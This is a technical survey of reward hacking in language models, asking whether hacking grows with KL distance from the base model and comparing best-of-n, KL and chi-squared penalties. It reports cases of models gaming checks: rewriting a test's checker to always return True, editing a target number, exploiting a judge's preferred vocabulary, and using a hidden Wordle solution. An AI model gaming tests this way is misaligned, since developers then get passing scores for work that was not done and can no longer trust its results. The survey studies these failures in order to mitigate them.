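# Distance from the base model and reward hacking

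## The question and the ways to measure distance

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. It arises in large language models because developers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they train on a substitute, such as a set of unit tests (short programs that run the model's code and check the results) or a second model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Both substitutes score some answers wrongly. Training a model to raise such a score usually improves the model at first, but later makes it better at exploiting the errors. Many researchers connect this change with the model's distance from its original behavior, and think the score becomes less reliable as training increases that distance. If they are right, hacking should be worst on tasks the original model can barely do, because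 training has to change the model most on those tasks.

Suppose a coding model earns one point when its program passes every test for a problem, and nothing otherwise. Before training, half of its attempts are correct on an easy problem and one in a thousand on a hard one. On each problem, one attempt in a hundred passes by cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of hacking in a small coding environment, one model cheated by rewriting the checking function in the test file so that it always returned True, and another changed the target number in the solution file to suit an expression it could write. Among passing attempts, correct programs outnumber cheats by 50 to 1 on the easy problem, while cheats outnumber correct programs by 10 to 1 on the hard one. Training that only makes passing attempts more frequent would therefore produce mostly correct programs on the easy problem and mostly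 cheats on the hard one, even with the same tests and loophole.

If the cheat on the hard problem is very rare, say one attempt in 100,000, correct programs outnumber cheats by 100 to 1, a higher ratio than on the other problem. The comparison therefore depends on how rare the cheat is as well as how rare the good behavior is.

### A hypothesis that evidence could refute

A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, gives the usual explanation for the turn. Early in training, high scores go with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward kinds of output that were scarce in the evaluator's training data. For those outputs, superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. This explanation fits a learned evaluator but not a test suite, which has no training data. For tests, the explanation is probably closer to the 10-to-1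 arithmetic above.

The hypothesis can be tested by comparing two tasks with the same scoring method, the same training method, and exploits that are equally common at the start. If it is true, then on the task where the starting model produces good outputs less often, true quality will peak after less training, or fall further after the peak, or exploits will take over sooner. A usable marker for when exploits take over is the hacking onset, which *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines as the first training step at which at least half of the model's sampled outputs exploit the loophole.

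It would count against the hypothesis if matched tasks behaved alike, or if hacking began later or was milder on the harder task. Finding only that models hack more on hard tasks would be weak evidence for it, because hard tasks may have weaker tests, more exploits or longer training runs, and any of these could produce the pattern even if distance had no effect.

### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

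For each prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. Researchers call this distribution a policy. The base policy is the policy before the optimization under study. In work on human feedback, it is usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations rather than the raw pretrained network. The proxy reward is the measurable score that training raises, and the gold reward is the true quality that score stands for.

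Researchers can't directly measure the true quality of thousands of outputs, so experiments use a stand-in, called the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then optimize against a proxy and check the gold score at every stage. For code, a fuller test suite can serve as the gold reward. Because the gold reward is only assumed to represent true quality, comparing it with the proxy won't reveal flaws that both share.

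The method that made these questions pressing is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model r on the assumption that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so the comparisons fix only differences in reward. They then train the policy π to maximize

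expected proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If every output the new policy produces is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as before, the policy has moved by one nat. In practice, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, developers sample outputs from the model in training, compute each one's log-probability under both policies, and subtract. KL is only loosely a distance, because KL(π ‖ π₀) and KL(π₀ ‖ π) generally differ. Recent recipes for training agents often drop the penalty by setting β to zero, and Lambert gives GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples. Developers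 can still measure the divergence without the penalty.

The penalized objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the base probability of each output by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, this multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). If β is 0.145, the multiplier is about 1,000. Ignoring cheats, the odds of passing the hard problem then rise from 1:999 to roughly even, and the pass rate on the easy one reaches 99.9%.

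Under the same solution, two outputs with equal proxy reward keep the same probability ratio they had in the base policy. If a correct program and a cheat both score 1, changing β won't make the correct one more likely relative to the cheat. Actual training only approximates this optimum, and because it uses a limited number of samples, it may amplify whichever kind of passing output turns up first.

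### Best-of-n and its KL formula

A simpler way to optimize needs no training. In best-of-n, one draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Researchers like it because the amount of optimization is a number they can set, and because a standard formula gives the distance:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the base model is calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives about 1.84 nats for n = 16 (2.77 − 0.94) and 8.01 nats for n = 8,192 (9.01 − 1.00). Because distance grows roughly with the logarithm of n, large distances require very many samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* puts the n needed for 10 nats at around 60,000.

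The formula is exact only when there are no ties. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general it is an upper bound, using a counterexample very close to the easy problem above. A model has two equally likely outputs, and one has a higher reward. Selection can at most return that output every time, which doubles its probability, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly right when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. Long answers scored by a reward model on a continuous scale probably meet that condition in most experiments, but pass-or-fail tests do not, because all passing programs tie.

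How much this matters depends on the success rate. If p is the chance that a single attempt passes, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) applies this formula to each problem separately, with its own p. If the selector breaks ties at random, the true KL is q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The values for the two coding problems, again without cheats, are as follows.

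| Success rate per attempt | n | Chance that best-of-n passes | Formula (nats) | True KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 16 | 99.998% | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 2 | 8,192 | almost 100% | 8.01 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 1.6% | 1.84 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,192 | 99.97% | 8.01 | 6.90 |

With 16 attempts at the hard problem, the model's distance from the base model is still small, because nearly all its attempts fail and the selector has nothing to choose between. When the proxy is pass-or-fail, plotting hacking against the formula shows how hacking varies with the number of attempts, not with distance from the base model.

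A success rate of one in a thousand is not unusual. On several benchmarks, the negative logarithm of the average success rate shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this can happen only if the success rates of individual problems have a heavy tail near zero.

### Three distances

The distance travelled is the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the base policy. The distance to the target is the negative log of the base policy's probability of producing a good output. The distance to the exploit is the negative log of the base policy's probability of producing a bad output that the proxy scores highly. All three distances depend on the prompt. In the opening case, the target is 0.7 nats away on the easy problem and 6.9 on the hard one, while the exploit is 4.6 nats away on both.

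If an optimized policy puts all its probability on a set of outputs whose total base probability is p, its KL divergence from the base policy is at least log(1/p) nats. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper about storing scanned text in databases, gives a short proof in its appendix. By the log-sum inequality, for positive numbers aᵢ and bᵢ with totals A and B, the sum of aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ) is at least A log(A/B). Let the aᵢ be the new probabilities of the outputs in the set and the bᵢ the old ones. Then A = 1 and B = p, which gives the bound. The divergence equals log(1/p) when the policy keeps the relative probabilities inside the set unchanged, as it does when one samples from the base policy until an output lands in the set.

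Always hitting a target that the base model hits one time in a thousand therefore takes about 6.9 nats, and always hitting one that it hits half the time takes 0.69. Partial success takes less. Applying the inequality to the set and to its complement shows that raising the hard problem's success rate from one in a thousand to one in two takes at least about 2.8 nats.

Here p is the total probability of all good outputs. Any one correct program may have a tiny probability even when half of all attempts are correct, so a researcher who scores a single reference solution under the base policy will overstate the distance to the target, perhaps by a lot. Theorists often use a related quantity, the coverage coefficient, which averages the ratio of a desired policy's probabilities to the base policy's.

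The bound holds in only one direction. A model can move far from the base model even when the target is close, because some of the KL can come from changes unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues make this point and add that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Within one method, KL gives clean trends.

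KL figures for a training run usually average over prompts, which can hide large changes on a few of them. If training fully solves ninety easy problems and ten hard ones like those above, the average can be as low as 1.3 nats, even though each hard problem needed 6.9.

The distances to the target and to the exploit take more work to measure than the distance travelled, because they require sampling from the base policy and counting how often each behaviour appears. If a thousand attempts produce no success, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, and sixteen attempts are too few to distinguish a rate of one in a hundred from one in a million. Deng and colleagues sort every output into correct, hacking or other, which gives both rates from the same samples. Few other designs do this, and a study that doesn't can easily attribute an effect to the target being rare when it was caused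 by the exploit being common.

### Hacking and overoptimization

Gao and colleagues use "overoptimization" for the harm that comes from optimizing too much against a reward model. Strictly, it is the stage when proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. Reward hacking is a broader term for earning proxy reward through the proxy's errors or loopholes rather than through the intended task, whatever happens to gold reward.

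A model can hack its reward in most of its outputs without overoptimization, as the hard coding problem with the one-in-a-hundred cheat shows. Correct programs and cheats score the same, so their ratio stays at 1 to 10 as β shrinks toward zero in the exact solution above, and the model ends up producing about 9% correct programs and 91% cheats. True success rises from 0.1% to 9% without falling along the way, so there is no overoptimization in this run.

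Suppose instead that correct programs score 0.9 and cheats score 1, perhaps because one of the tests is faulty. As β shrinks, the share of correct programs rises to about 4% at a β near 0.15, then falls toward zero while the average score keeps rising. This is overoptimization, and a score difference of only 0.1 is enough to cause it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking differently. For them, a proxy is a reward that correlates with true reward on the base policy's behavior, as average traffic speed does with short commutes when people drive normally. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves true reward below the base policy's level. The correlation requirement sensibly excludes absurd cases, such as a system that maximizes the exact negative of true reward. That system does badly, but nobody would say it had hacked a proxy. However, the threshold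 works poorly for rare behavior. In the faulty-test example, true success drops below its starting level only once β is under about 0.02, long after cheats have become dominant. If the base policy succeeds once in a thousand tries, a pass-or-fail measure of quality can barely fall, so very little would count as hacking under this definition on the tasks where the hypothesis predicts the most.

Cases without any decline occur in practice. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a revised prompt that adopted an automated judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate on one of the judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, did not change. Wahi also points out that an exploit can be present from the beginning, in which case optimization may concentrate on it without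 moving far from the starting point.

The distinction also affects how to interpret the move away from KL penalties. Lambert links this move to the view that verifiable rewards, such as tests, are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. That may well be true even if models hack verifiable rewards a great deal.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical bounds can limit the damage possible at a given distance, but they cannot show whether real training comes near that limit. Experiments with a gold reward track true quality throughout optimization. Accuracy tests on unfamiliar outputs show whether a reward model's scores become less accurate away from its training data, before anything has been optimized against it.

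Repeated sampling against tests keeps the model fixed, so researchers can count correct outputs and false positives (wrong outputs that the tests accept) on both easy and hard problems. Reinforcement learning with loopholes also shows how training amplifies some behaviors over others, which these counts don't capture. Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate alone does not determine the onset of hacking. Fine-tuning studies change the starting model itself, so they test most directly whether its distance from the target is a cause of reward hacking.

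Tests of finished models show what a model does when it encounters an exploit outside training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), for instance, plants a hidden solution in the word game Wordle and records when models use it, which is often only after several games. Such tests can reveal more hacking on harder tasks, but the base policy's success rate, its exploit rate, and the amount of prior optimization are usually unknown.

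## Theory: error bounds that grow with distance from the base model

Developers usually check a proxy on outputs from the base policy, where they can compare its scores with better judgments. Optimization then changes which outputs the model produces, so an error too rare to affect the original check can become common. The strongest theoretical argument for the hypothesis is an inequality that limits how much this change can increase the proxy's average error. The limit rises with distance from the base policy.

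### From errors on base outputs to errors after optimization

For a single prompt, let Δ(y) be the absolute difference between the proxy reward and the gold reward of output y, and let e² be the average of Δ² over outputs from the base policy π₀. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a proxy with e = 0.01 looks excellent on base outputs. The aim is to bound the average of Δ over outputs from an optimized policy π.

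1. Write that average as the sum of π(y) Δ(y) over all outputs.
2. Multiply and divide each term by π₀(y). With w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y), the sum becomes the average of w(y) Δ(y) under the base policy. Statisticians call this step a change of measure.
3. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average of a product is at most the square root of the average of w² times the square root of the average of Δ², both under the base policy.
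4. The average of Δ² is e². The average of w² under π₀ equals the average of w under π, which is the coverage coefficient C of the optimized policy.

The result is

average proxy error under π ≤ √(C e²) = e√C

C equals 1 if the policy has not changed. Best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by at most n, so its C is at most n.

Suppose the good outputs have total base probability p, and π draws from the base policy until it gets one of them. Every good output becomes 1/p times as likely, so C = 1/p. No policy that produces only good outputs can have a smaller C. In the coding example from the previous section, C is 2 for the easy problem and 1,000 for the hard one. For this π, the distance to the target is the logarithm of C, so each extra 1.4 nats of distance doubles the upper bound on the proxy's average error.

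A proxy can reach this ceiling. Suppose e is 0.01 and the base model produces a good output with probability 1 in 1,600. If the proxy is exact on all other outputs, it can be wrong by 0.4 on every good output, because 0.4² / 1,600 = 0.0001 = e². A developer who checked 1,600 outputs from the base model would expect to see only one that the proxy gets wrong.

### A limit that applies to every algorithm

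Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this reasoning into a limit on what any selection method can achieve. The method may sample from the base policy, see each output's probability and query the proxy. Its loss, or regret, is the gold reward of some better comparator policy minus the gold reward of the outputs it returns. They proved that for any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base policy allows, there is a proxy with error e, a gold reward and a comparator with coverage at most C for which the loss is at least

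¼ √(C e²)

With e = 0.01, the ceiling on proxy error and this lower bound are as follows.

| C | Base probability of the target | Distance to the target (nats) | Ceiling on average proxy error | Lower bound on worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 in 16 | 2.8 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 160 | 1 in 160 | 5.1 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1,600 | 1 in 1,600 | 7.4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

A proxy with the same measured accuracy can therefore lead to ten times as much loss on the rarest target as on the most common one. Later work uses the bound as a benchmark. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), for example, presents selection algorithms that match the bound and satisfy a formal privacy guarantee.

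The proof uses a proxy that scores every output zero, and the gold reward is chosen after the method's policy is known. If that policy has moved far from the base policy, the gold reward is set low on the outputs it favors, so the base policy does better. If it has stayed close, the gold reward is set high on outputs it neglects, so a comparator policy far from the base does better.

Doing worse than the base policy resembles reward hacking, but failing to match a distant comparator is only a missed gain. If the proxy scores every output zero, best-of-n with random tie-breaking would return ordinary base outputs, so its entire loss in this construction is a missed gain. The lower bound therefore shows that a slightly inaccurate proxy may not help find rare good behavior, but it doesn't show that optimizing toward such behavior makes a model worse.

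### Best-of-n and the best number of samples

Huang and colleagues also analyzed best-of-n directly, and here hacking does appear. With rewards from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, they bound its loss by

C/n + √(n e²)

where C belongs to the comparator. The C/n part falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an output as good as the comparator's. The √(n e²) part rises. It comes from the change-of-measure inequality, since the coverage coefficient of best-of-n can be as large as n.

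The two parts are equal when n = (C/e)^(2/3), and the loss is then of order (C e²)^(1/3). With e = 0.01 and C = 16, they are equal at about 137 samples, where each is 0.12. For the rarer target, with C = 1,600, they are equal at about 2,950 samples, where each is 0.54. Their sum then exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound provides no guarantee in that case.

This supports only part of the hypothesis. A rarer target worsens the best result the theory can guarantee, but it also raises the best n, because finding a good output takes more draws. If real curves followed the bound, true quality would peak at a larger n on a hard task. The √(n e²) term doesn't depend on the comparator, so at a given n it is the same for easy and hard tasks.

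Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n can lose about √(n e²), up to logarithmic factors. In their example, the comparator has a small C, so a good policy lies close to the base policy. The loss comes from drawing too many samples, which moves best-of-n too far from the base policy.

The guarantee improves when matching the comparator never requires raising an output's probability by more than a fixed factor. Pass-or-fail rewards satisfy this condition because sampling until a correct output appears multiplies every correct output's probability by the same factor, 1/p. Under this condition, about C log(1/e) samples are enough, or roughly 74 for C = 16 and 7,400 for C = 1,600. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n then comes within constants and a logarithmic factor of the general lower bound.

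### Why a chi-squared penalty works where a KL penalty can fail

Best-of-n has one setting, n, which controls both how widely it searches and how far it can move from the base policy. A penalty on distance lets the two be controlled separately, but the choice of distance matters. The chi-squared divergence of a policy from the base policy is C − 1, so penalizing it limits C, which appears in the error bound.

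Suppose π maximizes average proxy reward minus (β/2)(C − 1), where this C is its own coverage coefficient. Write C* for the comparator's. The loss has three parts:

- The proxy may undervalue the comparator's outputs, by at most e√C* on average.
- The comparator may have higher proxy reward than π. Because π maximizes the penalized objective, this difference is at most (β/2)(C* − C).
- The proxy may overvalue the outputs of π, by at most e√C. Hacking enters here. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, e√C is at most (β/2)C + e²/(2β).

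Adding these cancels the terms in C and leaves e√C* + (β/2)C* + e²/(2β). Setting β = e/√C* makes this equal to 2e√C*, which is eight times the lower bound for any C* and e. The bound now depends on how far the comparator is from the base model, and no longer on how far the optimized policy moved.

With a KL penalty the cancellation can fail, because C can be very large even when KL is small. Consider two policies that each have a KL of 1.06 nats from the base policy. The first draws only from a set of outputs containing 35% of the base policy's probability, so its C is 2.9. The second behaves like the base policy 90% of the time and otherwise produces one particular output with a base probability of one in a million, which makes its C about 10,000. With e = 0.01, the proxy's average error is at most 0.017 on the first policy's outputs. On the second policy's outputs, the rare output alone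 can contribute an average error of 0.1, because it is so rare under the base policy that scoring it 1 when it is worthless adds only a millionth to e².

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argued against relying on a KL penalty when training on a fixed set of human preferences. They concluded that overoptimization happens at least partly because current algorithms use the data badly, rather than entirely because the data lack the necessary information. Earlier guarantees for KL-penalized methods depend on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy that training could reach. An exploit far from the base model can make that coefficient huge even when the target policy is close to the base model. With a chi-squared penalty, the guarantee depends only on the target policy's coverage coefficient. Their method changes one line of direct preference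 optimization, a popular technique that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

The two penalties also produce different policies. Under the KL penalty, the base probability of an output with proxy reward r is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). Under chi-squared, the factor is (r − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. An unusually high proxy reward therefore increases an output's probability linearly instead of exponentially.

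But in both cases, the factor depends only on the score. If correct programs and cheats both score 1, a chi-squared penalty leaves ten cheats for every correct program on the hard problem, just as KL does. Chi-squared does somewhat better than KL when cheats score higher. In the faulty-test example, where correct programs score 0.9 and cheats score 1, the share of correct programs peaks at about 8% under chi-squared, compared with 4% under KL. At the chi-squared peak, cheats still make up more than 90% of the outputs.

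### Applying the penalty at inference time

Huang and colleagues built a method that applies the chi-squared penalty without training the model. It works as follows:

1. Draw N outputs from the base policy and score them with the proxy.
2. Find the λ for which the factors (r − λ)/β, with negative values replaced by zero, average 1 over the sample.
3. Go through a set of N base outputs and accept each with probability equal to its factor divided by the largest factor possible.
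4. Return the first accepted output.

Here β limits how far the policy moves from the base model, and N sets only the amount of computation. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds however large N is. The number of samples needed to simulate the KL-penalized policy in the same way can grow exponentially in 1/β, while for the chi-squared version it is roughly proportional to 1/β.

They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using the correctness of the final answer as the gold reward. For each problem they generated about 20,000 responses from each base model and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. With a weak reward model from the OpenAssistant project, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of the chi-squared method kept rising.

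At 8,192 samples, with Mistral-7B as the base model, best-of-n was 12% less accurate than the base model in relative terms, and the chi-squared method was 4% more accurate. With ArmoRM, the best of the four reward models, best-of-n did better, raising accuracy by 64% compared with 53% for the chi-squared method. The comparison favors the chi-squared method because the researchers used the best β for it but kept best-of-n at a large, untuned n. When they tuned both, the two methods performed similarly, which the researchers attribute to the pass-or-fail reward.

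The same experiments allow a rough check of the hypothesis because the researchers also used MATH, a much harder set of problems. With the OpenAssistant reward model and 8,192 samples, Mistral-7B lost 20% of its accuracy on MATH and 12% on GSM8K. Phi-3-Mini instead gained 3% on MATH and lost 6% on GSM8K. These results are weak evidence in either direction, because the margins of error on MATH were several points wide and relative changes look larger when a model starts from a low score.

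Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, raise a more basic objection to using squared error to measure the proxy's error. Doubling every proxy score changes the squared error but never changes which output best-of-n selects. They instead measure how often the proxy and the true reward rank two base outputs differently, and they judge a policy by how often its outputs beat those of the base policy. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than a variant they propose. They regard the earlier result against best-of-n as an artifact of its assumptions. But in their analysis best-of-n still hacks the proxy at large n, and the number of samples needed still depends on how much rarer good outputs are under the base policy than under the comparator. This leaves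 the case for chi-squared weaker than the case that distance from the base model matters.

### Chi-squared penalties in reinforcement learning

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a similar bound for reinforcement learning. Let ρ be the proxy's correlation with true reward on the base policy's behavior. If each reward is expressed in standard deviations under the base policy, their theorem is

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) χ²))

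where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. With ρ = 0.9, a policy that moves entirely onto behavior with base probability 1 in 16 needs a proxy gain of 1.7 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement. For behavior with base probability 1 in 1,600, it needs 17.4.

For a system that acts over many steps, the theorem measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they encounter and the actions they take over time. The usual penalty in language-model training compares only their choices in each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step was close to the base policy as measured by the usual penalty, but it drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

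In the experiments, applying the penalty to situations and actions instead of individual choices mattered more than replacing KL with chi-squared. In the insulin task, the base policy's true reward was about −72,600. A KL penalty on individual choices gave −73,400, a KL penalty on situations and actions gave −48,900, and a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions gave −47,600. Training with no penalty gave −599,000.

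For a language model answering a single prompt, the two ways of measuring divergence coincide. In this setting, the true reward, represented by a larger reward model, was 16.37 for the base policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The 0.13 advantage of chi-squared over KL is smaller than the 0.27 variation across KL runs, and much smaller than the benefit of having any penalty. The results with penalties use the best strength for each method, which developers would find harder to pick without access to the true reward.

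Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation. If G is the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, the guarantee becomes

gain in true reward ≥ ρG − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − G²)

Only the amount by which χ² exceeds G² counts against the policy. Distance is therefore harmless in this formula if the policy moved away from the base model only in the way that raises the proxy most efficiently.

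In the hard coding problem with the one-in-a-hundred cheat, passing the tests has a correlation of 0.3 with being correct. A policy that always passes and keeps the base policy's mixture of correct programs and cheats has χ² and G² both equal to about 90. The formula then gives a true success rate of 9%, up from 0.1%, which is the best available without distinguishing cheats from correct programs. A policy that always passes by cheating has the same G, a χ² of 99 and a worst-case success rate of zero. The two policies' KL divergences from the base policy are 4.5 and 4.6 nats, so a limit on total distance could hardly separate them.

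### What distance permits

All these guarantees are for the worst case over possible rewards, in which a proxy's errors lie wherever they would do the most harm, but real errors may lie elsewhere. Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K problem for which ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer. Drawing more samples could only help there, and they acknowledge that their assumptions may be too pessimistic in such cases. The average error e also does not show whether a proxy has many small errors or a few huge ones (the heavy-tailed case), and that difference can matter more than distance.

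The bounds also hold e fixed while C varies, but developers can change e. If they collect new judgments on outputs from a partly trained model, they can measure and correct the proxy's errors on those outputs. The relevant distance is then from the partly trained model, which may be much closer to the target than the base policy.

Wahi gives a bound that can be computed without knowing how accurate the proxy is on the base model's outputs. The proxy gap is average proxy reward minus average true reward. If the proxy's error always lies in a range of width M, moving to a policy with a given KL divergence from the base model changes the gap by at most M√(KL/2). M is 1 for tests that sometimes pass wrong programs but never fail correct ones, so the bound reaches 1, the largest possible gap, at 2 nats. Solving the hard coding problem every time requires at least 6.9 nats, where the bound rules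 nothing out.

Wahi also proves that the largest possible gap over a set of policies is at least as great as over any subset. But a policy that moves farther from the base model can have a smaller gap than one that stays closer. For example, suppose the base model is equally likely to produce any of three outputs, all worthless, and the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. A policy that moves 0.28 nats by making the first output more common reduces the gap from 0.33 to 0.15, while one that moves only 0.013 nats, toward the second output, raises it to 0.40.

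In a further calculation, Wahi varies the distance to the exploit while keeping the base policy and the true rewards the same, and finds that the closer exploit lowers true reward sooner. There are five possible outputs, and the base policy's average true reward is 0.31. When the proxy's highest score goes to a poor output with base probability 0.5%, best-of-n raises true reward to about 0.68 before it falls toward 0.10. When the highest score goes to a worthless output that the base policy already produces half the time, true reward falls from the start. Always producing this common output takes 0.7 nats, compared with 5.3 for the rare one.

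## Theory: why the shape of the proxy's errors can matter more than distance

The coverage bounds assume the worst case for where the proxy's errors lie. Under more specific assumptions, one can calculate how optimization changes true reward, and the result often depends little on how far the policy has moved. Some policies stay very close to the base policy but increase proxy reward only through the proxy's errors, while others move far from it and keep improving in true reward.

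### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true reward and X is error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their results depend on how quickly the probability of an error falls with its size under the base policy. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, as 1/t³ does. Otherwise its tail is light, like that of the normal distribution.

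Suppose that V and X are independent and normal, with variances 1 and σ². Researchers call the reweighting by exp(U/β) that solves the KL-penalized objective exponential tilting. Since exp(U/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), tilting raises average true reward by 1/β and average error by σ²/β. The KL divergence is (1 + σ²)/(2β²), so

gain in true reward = √(2 KL / (1 + σ²))

At 10 nats, the gain is 3.2 standard deviations of true reward if σ = 1, and 1.4 if σ = 3. A noisier proxy slows the improvement but never reverses it. Kwa and colleagues proved a more general result: if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

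With heavy tails, they construct a policy that earns a huge proxy reward without moving far:

1. Choose a constant c and a high threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs with proxy reward above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities unchanged.
3. Scale down all other outputs slightly to compensate.

The boosted outputs each score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the base probability of scoring above t. For a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases. For an exponential tail, log(1/P) equals t, so the KL stays near c. The figures for c = 10 are as follows.

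| Base probability of scoring above t | t | New probability | KL (nats) | Gain in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 15 |
| 1/t³ | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 15 |
| exp(−t) | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 10 |
| exp(−t) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10.0 | 10 |

A larger c gives a larger gain, so a heavy-tailed proxy allows any average reward at any KL above zero. If true reward is light-tailed, a KL near zero also keeps its average near the base level, so none of the gain is real. In the second row, the exploits are 41 nats from the base policy, yet the policy has moved almost no distance. (Its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so a chi-squared penalty would rule it out.)

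The result shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both proxy reward and KL, which could still improve true reward. This failure also can't occur when the reward is bounded, so it can't explain hacking of pass-or-fail tests. In a companion post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, they suggest another remedy, capping how much more likely any action can become. A reader objected that outputs with such extreme rewards would have to appear during training, where developers could easily spot them as outliers. The respondent agreed that this was true of current methods but said that developers might not be able to observe the outliers with future ones.

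The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appear to have light tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and with Starling 7B, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring sequences found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed total score suggests light-tailed error without proving it. They expect heavy tails to be more common where rewards come from open-ended outcomes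 such as financial returns. Clipping the reward would create another problem there, because a trading system would get no extra penalty for losses beyond the clipping limit.

### Errors that depend on quality

Light-tailed errors should have protected reward models from overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because real errors are not independent of true reward.

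*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n when true reward is bounded and the proxy's errors are independent of it. With normal errors, true reward rises toward its maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off above the base model's average. With heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, it eventually falls back to that average. In simulations with heavy-tailed errors, a stronger correlation between proxy and true reward delayed and softened the decline but did not prevent it.

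True reward does not end below its starting level in any of these cases. But Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n with one reward model made Mistral-7B less accurate than without any selection, which suggests that the reward model's errors depend on quality.

Even normal errors can then cause severe hacking. Suppose half of a model's outputs are good and half are bad. Good outputs score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and bad outputs score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Among outputs scoring exactly 1, 69% are good. The share falls to 45% at a score of 3 and 1.5% at a score of 5, because bad outputs' scores vary more and so make up most of the extreme ones. Gui and colleagues proved that with normal errors of this kind, best-of-n converges to the level of true reward at which the scores are noisiest. If that level is low, selection ends up worse than picking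 an output at random.

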